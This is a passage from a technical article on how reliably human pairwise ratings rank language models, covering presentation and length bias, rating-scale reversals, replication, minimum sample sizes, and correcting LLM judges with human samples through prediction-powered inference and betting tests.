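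The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Good models may write clear, well-structured answers because they understand the question, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage. Across 38 of the models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability, and the fully adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and point out that only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed could separate the effects of the two.

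*compar:IA* warns that people may also favour confident or conversational answers over cautious ones with equally good information, and may take a fast response for a reliable one. Showing both finished outputs at once can remove the effect of speed, but confidence is part of the text, so accounting for it requires a separate check of the facts. The gap between preference and quality can be serious in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preference for clinical answers was negatively associated with ratings of the qualities that matter most for safety.

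### Why averaged scores can reverse a preference

Asking for graded scores instead of choices doesn't solve this, and it adds another problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) that averaging ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 can reverse a person's true preference. Suppose a rater values every output of A at 2.9, half of B's outputs at 1.1, and the other half at 4.1. A is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6. If the rater rounds each value up to a whole number, A always scores 3 and B scores 2 or 5, so B has the higher average, by 3.5 to 3.

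Rounding can reverse the order of two systems only if it favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them, which can happen only when they are less than one point apart. Most comparisons between good systems are that close. People also use the scale differently, and someone whose scores range from 0 to 100 has more influence on the average than someone whose scores stay between 90 and 100.

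Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing each person several outputs from both systems and asking for the probability that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 people on stories written by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Their method recovered all five results they expected, while averaging scores recovered two. Five is a generous count, because one expected result was that people had no preference, which they treated as confirmed by an inconclusive test, and another was significant only at the 0.10 level.

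The method suits Hoeffding's inequality because each person contributes a single number between 0 and 1. With 90 people, the half-width at the 0.05 level is 0.13. The average of 0.575 in favour of the largest GPT-3 over the next largest would therefore not settle which model is better, although it was highly significant in the original t-test.

### Why a repeat study may disagree

Two correct studies can reach different verdicts. If each has 50 percent power, then half the time one will certify A and the other will end undecided, and these results don't conflict. A repeat that certifies B is more troubling because it contradicts the first verdict.

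This can happen when each study measures its own panel precisely. At ρ = 0.05, the true win rates of different panels of 20 people have a standard deviation of about 0.025. If A's win rate among people in general is 0.52, about one panel in five prefers B. With enough ratings from such a panel, an analyst who treats them as independent will certify that B is better, which is true for those 20 people but not for people in general. Two panels will have opposite preferences about a third of the time. Even two runs of the same crowdsourcing test on different days needed clearly different numbers of ratings.

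Riley and colleagues measure this risk with the stable ranking probability. They simulate pairs of studies and calculate the share of pairs in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. This standard is strict for a long ranking. If a study finds 40 significant differences and each has an independent 98 percent chance of keeping its direction, the chance that all 40 keep it is less than half.

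In their translation data, two raters often ordered the systems differently on a single document. Average agreement was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averaging over all the documents that two raters shared raised agreement to 0.69 and 0.85, respectively, but some disagreement remained. A significance test that treats documents as independent doesn't account for preferences that a rater has across documents.

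The stable ranking probability for English–German roughly doubled when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document. Without this rule, one system may happen to get the more lenient raters. In a forced choice between two systems, the same rater always judges both. With more systems, the evaluator has to arrange this, for instance by giving one rater all the pairs for a prompt.

### What a report should state

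To check a ranking decision, a reader must be able to repeat the calculation and judge whom the result applies to. The report should give:

- the exact versions and settings of the systems, and the dates on which they produced the outputs
- where the prompts came from, how the evaluator selected them, and whether any appeared more than once
- who the raters were, how the evaluator recruited them, and how many ratings each one gave
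- the wording of the question, the treatment of ties, and how the evaluator randomised positions and item order
- the rules for excluding ratings, when the evaluator set them, and the result with the excluded ratings restored
- the numbers of wins, losses and ties for every pair, including pairs that stayed undecided
- the error level, the directions tested, the number of claims sharing the error level, and either the planned number of ratings or the stopping rule
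- the spread of the personal averages, and the half-width that follows from treating each person as one observation
- the win rate when A's output was the longer one, and when it was the shorter

Most of this fits in a short table, but a full check requires the individual ratings. Jha had to set aside one dataset because it contained only combined scores, with no record of who gave them. A file with one row per rating could list an anonymous rater number, the prompt, the positions, the time and the choice. Anyone could then recompute the correlation between ratings and test a different exclusion rule.

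## What human ratings alone cannot settle, and what automatic judges add

Better stopping rules can reduce the number of ratings a comparison needs, but only so far, because each forced choice provides limited evidence about which system people prefer. When the two systems are nearly tied, each choice provides very little.

### The fewest ratings any rule can use

If A's win rate is p, a rating for A is 2p times as probable as it would be if people had no preference, and a rating for B is 2(1 − p) times as probable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios when p is the true win rate:

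D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

D is zero for a tie and close to 2m² when the margin m is small. At a win rate of 0.56, D is 0.00722 and 2m² is 0.0072.

Suppose a rule certifies a ranking of two equal systems with probability at most δ, however long the study runs, and is certain to reach a decision eventually if people do prefer A. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that such a rule needs on average at least

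ln(1/δ) / D

ratings. For forced choices, a short argument gives the same result. When the rule stops, let R be the number of times more probable the ratings are under the win rate p than under a tie. The probability of certifying two equal systems is then the average of 1/R over studies in which p is true, so this average can be at most δ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ln R must be at least ln(1/δ). Each rating adds D to ln R on average, so the average study needs at least ln(1/δ)/D ratings.

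At a margin of 0.06 and an error level of 0.05, the minimum is 415 ratings. The Hoeffding process M takes about 420 on average when the analyst has tuned it to that margin, so a better rule could save only about five ratings. If the rule may miss one real preference in ten, a similar argument lowers the minimum to about 330, and Wald's test takes about 350.

An analyst who doesn't know the margin needs somewhat more ratings. Agrawal and colleagues also show that the average number of ratings for a rule that works at every margin must grow slightly faster than 1/D as the margin shrinks. The extra factor is of the order of ln(ln(1/D)), which rises only from about 2.1 at a margin of 0.01 to 2.6 at 0.001. The theorem gives the rate of growth, not an exact multiplier, but the square of the margin clearly affects the number of ratings far more than this factor does.

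### What a margin of 0.01 costs

At an error level of 0.05, the minimum is about 15,000 ratings for a margin of 0.01, which is roughly the margin between the top two models on Arena. For the margin of 0.004 implied by Arena's votes without ties, the minimum is about 94,000 ratings.

The cost of 15,000 ratings depends on who gives them. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid two cents for each judgment of a pair of short sentences, and at that rate the ratings cost 300 dollars. If specialists need ten minutes per item and earn 90 dollars an hour, the ratings take 2,500 hours and cost 225,000 dollars.

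The evaluator also needs enough people. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, 750 raters could never provide as much information as 15,000 independent ratings, however many ratings each person gave. Many evaluators would sensibly leave such a comparison undecided, because all this effort would establish only that A has two more wins than losses per hundred ratings.

### Whether a better choice of prompts helps

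The evaluator might try to do better by concentrating ratings on the most informative prompts. If prompts of type i make up a share wᵢ of the total, have a margin mᵢ and receive Nᵢ ratings, the total information is about 2ΣNᵢmᵢ². Lee has two theorems on how to divide the ratings.

The first theorem is about the worst case. However the ratings are divided among the types of prompt, the entire preference might lie in the type with the fewest ratings relative to its share of prompts. Rating each type in proportion to its share ensures that no type is underrepresented, and Lee proves that no other division has a substantially better worst case.

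Lee interprets this as a result about preferences spread evenly over many types, although the proof relies on a preference concentrated where the evaluator didn't expect it. A simpler argument shows that the conclusion is still right for evenly spread preferences. If every type has a margin of the same size, the sum is the same however the evaluator divides the ratings.

The second theorem shows how much Lee's two-stage scheme can gain when most of the preference is concentrated in a few prompt types. In the earlier example, people prefer A by a margin of 0.20 on a fifth of all prompts and have no preference on the rest. If that fifth consists of four out of 20 equally common types, a rating on one of those four carries five times as much information as the average rating. If screening takes 30 ratings per type and finds the right four, the study needs about 670 ratings in total instead of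 1,640.

Real data showed little of this benefit. Lee replayed existing votes and found no average gain on Chatbot Arena, where prompts were grouped into broad types such as language. On MT-Bench, the scheme raised the average chance of detecting a preference from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Both figures are poor, because a test with a 5 percent error level can reach nearly 5 percent through false alarms alone.

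The theorems also concern detecting any preference on any type of prompt, which isn't enough to rank the systems. If people prefer A by 60 to 40 on half of all prompts and B by 60 to 40 on the other half, there is a difference to detect under Lee's theory, but neither system is better overall.

The test Lee uses to show that the limit is attainable also requires knowing every prompt's margin in advance. Without that knowledge, detection can be impossible. Suppose each prompt has one rating and a margin of either 0.25 or −0.25, chosen at random with equal probability. Each rating is then equally likely to favour A or B, as it would be if nobody had a preference, so no test can tell the two situations apart.

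Finally, concentrating ratings on some prompts changes the claim unless the evaluator reweights the results. The reweighted win rate is Σwᵢp̂ᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the observed win rate for type i, and its variance is

Σ wᵢ²vᵢ/Nᵢ

where vᵢ is the variance of a single rating of that type. For forced choices near a tie, vᵢ is always close to 1/4, and proportional division is almost exactly the best. In the example, an evaluator who spent half the ratings on the four revealing types and then reweighted would need 39 percent more ratings than one who divided them proportionally. Lee's practical advice therefore holds for rankings too, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the worst case.

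Reweighting by prompt type helps slightly because it removes the chance variation in how many prompts of each type the sample contains, but in the example it reduces the variance by less than 3 percent. An automatic judge reads both outputs, so it might predict people's choices much better than prompt type does. The lower bound of 15,000 applies to rules that use only the human choices, so it does not cover rules that also use a judge's prediction for each item.

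### What automatic metrics saved before 2025

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used automatic metrics as control variates, a standard way of reducing noise in simulations. If the metric scores the outputs that humans rated higher than the rest, those outputs are probably better than average, so the analyst lowers the average human rating to compensate. The method reduced the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7 to 13 percent.

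They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, so better statistics couldn't have helped. One problem was that the metrics often gave low scores to correct answers with unusual wording. The other was that raters disagreed with each other, and a metric can predict that an output is good but not which rater will dislike it.

Rater disagreement also limits how many ratings an automatic judge can save in forced-choice comparisons. In the first run of the hard Mechanical Turk comparison, where Fleiss's kappa was 0.27, even a judge that predicted every item's true win rate exactly could have saved at most about 27 percent of the ratings.

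Deriu and colleagues combined metrics with early stopping in 2023. For summaries judged on relevance, they used 43 percent of the available ratings when they relied on human ratings alone and stopped each comparison once it seemed settled. Adding metrics reduced this to 40 percent, and a simulated ideal metric reduced it to 38 percent, so early stopping produced nearly all of the reduction. Metrics helped more with chatbots, where they lowered the share from 59 percent to between 49 and 53 percent, and hardly helped with translation.

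Some of the saving from early stopping came from accepting less reliable results. The method checked the results after every batch without correcting for the repeated checks. For translation, it declared a difference in 35 percent of system pairs for which the full set of human ratings showed no significant difference. Deriu and colleagues attribute such cases to the additional metric scores, but the version that used only human ratings had the same rate, so the repeated checks are a more likely cause.

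The metrics did much worse without human ratings. They agreed with the human evaluation on 47 percent of chatbot pairs, 52 percent of translation pairs and 55 percent of summarisation pairs, and they reversed the human ranking in 7 to 19 percent of pairs.

### Correcting a judge with a smaller human sample

Recent work mostly uses a correction called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of items, and people rate a smaller random sample that the judge also scores. The estimate is the judge's average over the large set plus the average human-minus-judge difference in the sample.

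Suppose people prefer A on 280 of 500 items and the judge prefers A on 320 of them. The human win rate minus the judge's is 0.56 − 0.64 = −0.08. If the judge prefers A on 62 percent of another 10,000 items, the corrected win rate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. If both sets of items come at random from the same population, the judge's bias cancels out on average, even when the judge is very wrong.

To see when this saves ratings, let H be 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let J be the same for the judge. With n human ratings and N other items for the judge alone, the variance of the corrected win rate is

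Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n

Judge verdicts cost little to collect, so N can be large and the first term small. The corrected estimate is then more precise than human ratings alone if Var(H − J) is less than Var(H), which is about 1/4 near a tie. H − J is zero when the person and the judge agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is at most the rate of disagreement. The judge is therefore useful if it disagrees with people on fewer than about a quarter of items.

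If the judge and the human raters disagree on 100 of the 500 items in the example, the 500 human ratings and 10,000 judge verdicts together are as precise as about 600 human ratings.

The analyst can improve on this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which works best near Cov(H, J)/Var(J). In the example, the best λ is 0.59, the corrected win rate becomes 0.548, and the combined data are as precise as about 750 human ratings. If the judge covers very many items, the share of human ratings saved is ρ², the squared correlation between H and J.

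The table assumes that people and the judge each choose A about half the time and that the judge covers very many items.

| Judge agrees with raters | Correlation | Human ratings needed, unweighted | Human ratings needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 160% | 96% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 120% | 84% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 40% | 36% |

An analyst who then applies Hoeffding's inequality loses all of this saving. The differences H − J run from −1 to 1, twice the range of a forced choice, so for 500 ratings the half-width at an error level of 0.05 doubles from 0.055 to 0.109. A betting test does benefit, because the judge reduces the variance of the scores. Near a tie, a well-tuned betting test needs about 2V ln(1/δ)/m² ratings, where V is the variance of the corrected scores, so reducing V reduces the number of ratings needed in the same proportion.

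### How much language-model judges save

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured ρ² for win rates on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. GPT-4 would have saved 12.2 percent of human ratings on Chatbot Arena and 11.9 percent on MT-Bench. A much smaller model, trained on human votes about other systems, would have saved 24.8 and 12.6 percent. In repeated small samples of the votes, the errors shrank as ρ² predicted.

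These savings would reduce the 15,000 ratings needed for a margin of 0.01 to about 13,200 with GPT-4 and 11,300 with the trained judge. Newer judges may do better, but these savings are only modestly larger than those the metrics of 2018 achieved.

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the saving from a small sample before the study, but 200 rated items give only a rough estimate. If the observed correlation is 0.35, the true saving could be from about 5 to 22 percent.

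Savings can be this low even though GPT-4 agrees with experts on about 85 percent of MT-Bench verdicts, since agreement can be high merely because one system is much better. If people prefer A on 85 percent of items, a judge that always picks A agrees with them 85 percent of the time but provides no information about which items are the exceptions. An evaluator should therefore measure the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts within the pair of systems being compared.

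*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, as may happen with new systems, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, even with unlimited judge verdicts. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. When raters must pick a winner and the systems are nearly tied, halving the number of ratings requires a judge that agrees with individual raters about 85 percent of the time, and people often agree with each other less than that.

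An evaluator who uses an automatic judge alone can misrank systems even when the judge's agreement with the true scores is high. A judge that agrees with them 90 percent of the time can overrate one system by 10 percentage points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its ranking is reliable only for systems more than 20 points apart.

The judge's errors can even follow a pattern that reverses the ranking. Suppose a model judges yes-or-no answers from systems that correctly answer every question it does, plus some it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers differs from the judge's own and is marked as a mistake, so the best system ranks last.

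Other corrections start from the judge's error rates. If the judge's verdicts match human preferences on 80 percent of the items where people prefer A and 80 percent of those where they prefer B, the analyst can estimate the human win rate from those verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) determines when this is more precise than using the same human labels for a direct estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's true- and false-positive rates in its estimate. *BayesJudge* (2026) also accounts for the errors of individual human raters, and for the judge's position bias by showing it each pair in both orders.

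The error rates must come from human ratings of the same two systems. Deriu and colleagues found that a metric's errors differed between pairs of systems, so error rates measured on one pair may not hold for another. Correcting for these errors also doesn't make a poor judge a good one. In tests of question-answering systems, *The RAT* (2026) found that large numbers of verdicts from a judge with many false positives couldn't replace even a modest number of human labels.

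Trying to remove a judge's known biases without human ratings is even riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge's verdicts for length. On a set of summaries where people also gave longer ones higher scores, the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best candidates. It helped only where people did not share the judge's preference for longer text.

### Stopping early while using a judge

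A betting test can include a judge and still allow the evaluator to stop at any time. Suppose the judge has scored every item in a fixed test set, so that its average J̄ is known exactly. People then rate items drawn at random, and after each rating the analyst computes

H − λ(J − J̄)

For any λ, the expected value of this score is the win rate on the test set. A gambler can therefore bet that the win rate exceeds one half, as in the earlier tests, and Ville's inequality limits the error rate. The analyst may adjust λ during the study, as long as each value depends only on earlier ratings. Hsu and Shekhar use predictions in a similar way, and their intervals remain valid when the predictions are wrong, but shrink more slowly.

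In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let the judge's verdict influence which items people rate, because human ratings are most useful where the judge is unreliable. But a plain average of the resulting ratings is biased, even with unlimited data, because uncertain items are overrepresented. The paper corrects for this by dividing each human-minus-judge difference by the probability that the item would go to a person. If uncertain items have a probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.1, a difference is multiplied by 2 in the first group and by 10 in the second.

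Their method gives time-uniform intervals for several systems at once. In simulations, sending people the items on which the judge was least reliable cost about half as much in total as choosing items uniformly. In a test on classifying customer-support tickets, the method chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by about 90 percent, though 40 successes are still compatible with an error rate of up to 7 percent. Classifying tickets also leaves less room for differences of taste than choosing between two essays, so an evaluator of text generators shouldn't expect a saving that large.

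*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for planning a study of this kind with a fixed sample. It also recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of item on which the judge predicts people badly. But the probability of human review shouldn't become too small for any item. At a probability of 0.01, a single disagreement gets a weight of 100, so a test based on betting has to use very small bets to avoid ruin.

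Some methods choose items without known selection probabilities. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) used metrics to sort items by predicted quality, then picked items at regular intervals while avoiding similar ones. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the full human rankings, compared with 0.68 for random samples. However, none of the bounds applies to items chosen by a fixed rule. Drawing items at random within groups of similar predicted quality would keep much of the benefit and allow a valid error level.

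### When a judge is worth adding

A mixed evaluation is most worthwhile when human ratings are expensive. Suppose the comparison that needs 15,000 specialist ratings costs 15 dollars per rating, and a judge with the 24.8 percent saving scores 150,000 items at one cent each. The judge costs 1,500 dollars, not counting the cost of generating the extra outputs, and saves about 50,000 dollars in human ratings. If the ratings came from crowdworkers at two cents each, the same judge would save about 70 dollars in ratings.

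An automatic judge also makes a study easier to extend. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts assessed how language models handle executive decisions, describes human evaluation as the best method for such open-ended tasks. But it acknowledges that a second group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. An automatic judge can apply the same procedure next year if the same version is still available, which would make its verdicts repeatable, though not necessarily right.

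Human ratings have to remain the standard because an automatic judge's errors can depend on which system it is rating, as they did with Shy-hunyuan-MT in the 2025 translation comparison. Once developers train against a particular judge, its past agreement with people is weak evidence of how well it will rate their next system. A fresh random sample of human ratings for each comparison can reveal whether the judge's errors have changed. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes this approach for search results, measuring the judge's bias instead of trying to build a better judge.

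The correction also carries over the weaknesses of the human ratings. If raters favour longer documents, as the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues did, a judge that correctly favoured a shorter document would appear biased in the sample, and the correction would shift its verdicts toward longer documents. To find out whether the shorter document contained better legal analysis, the evaluator would have to ask the lawyers that question directly, or check the analysis against the law.
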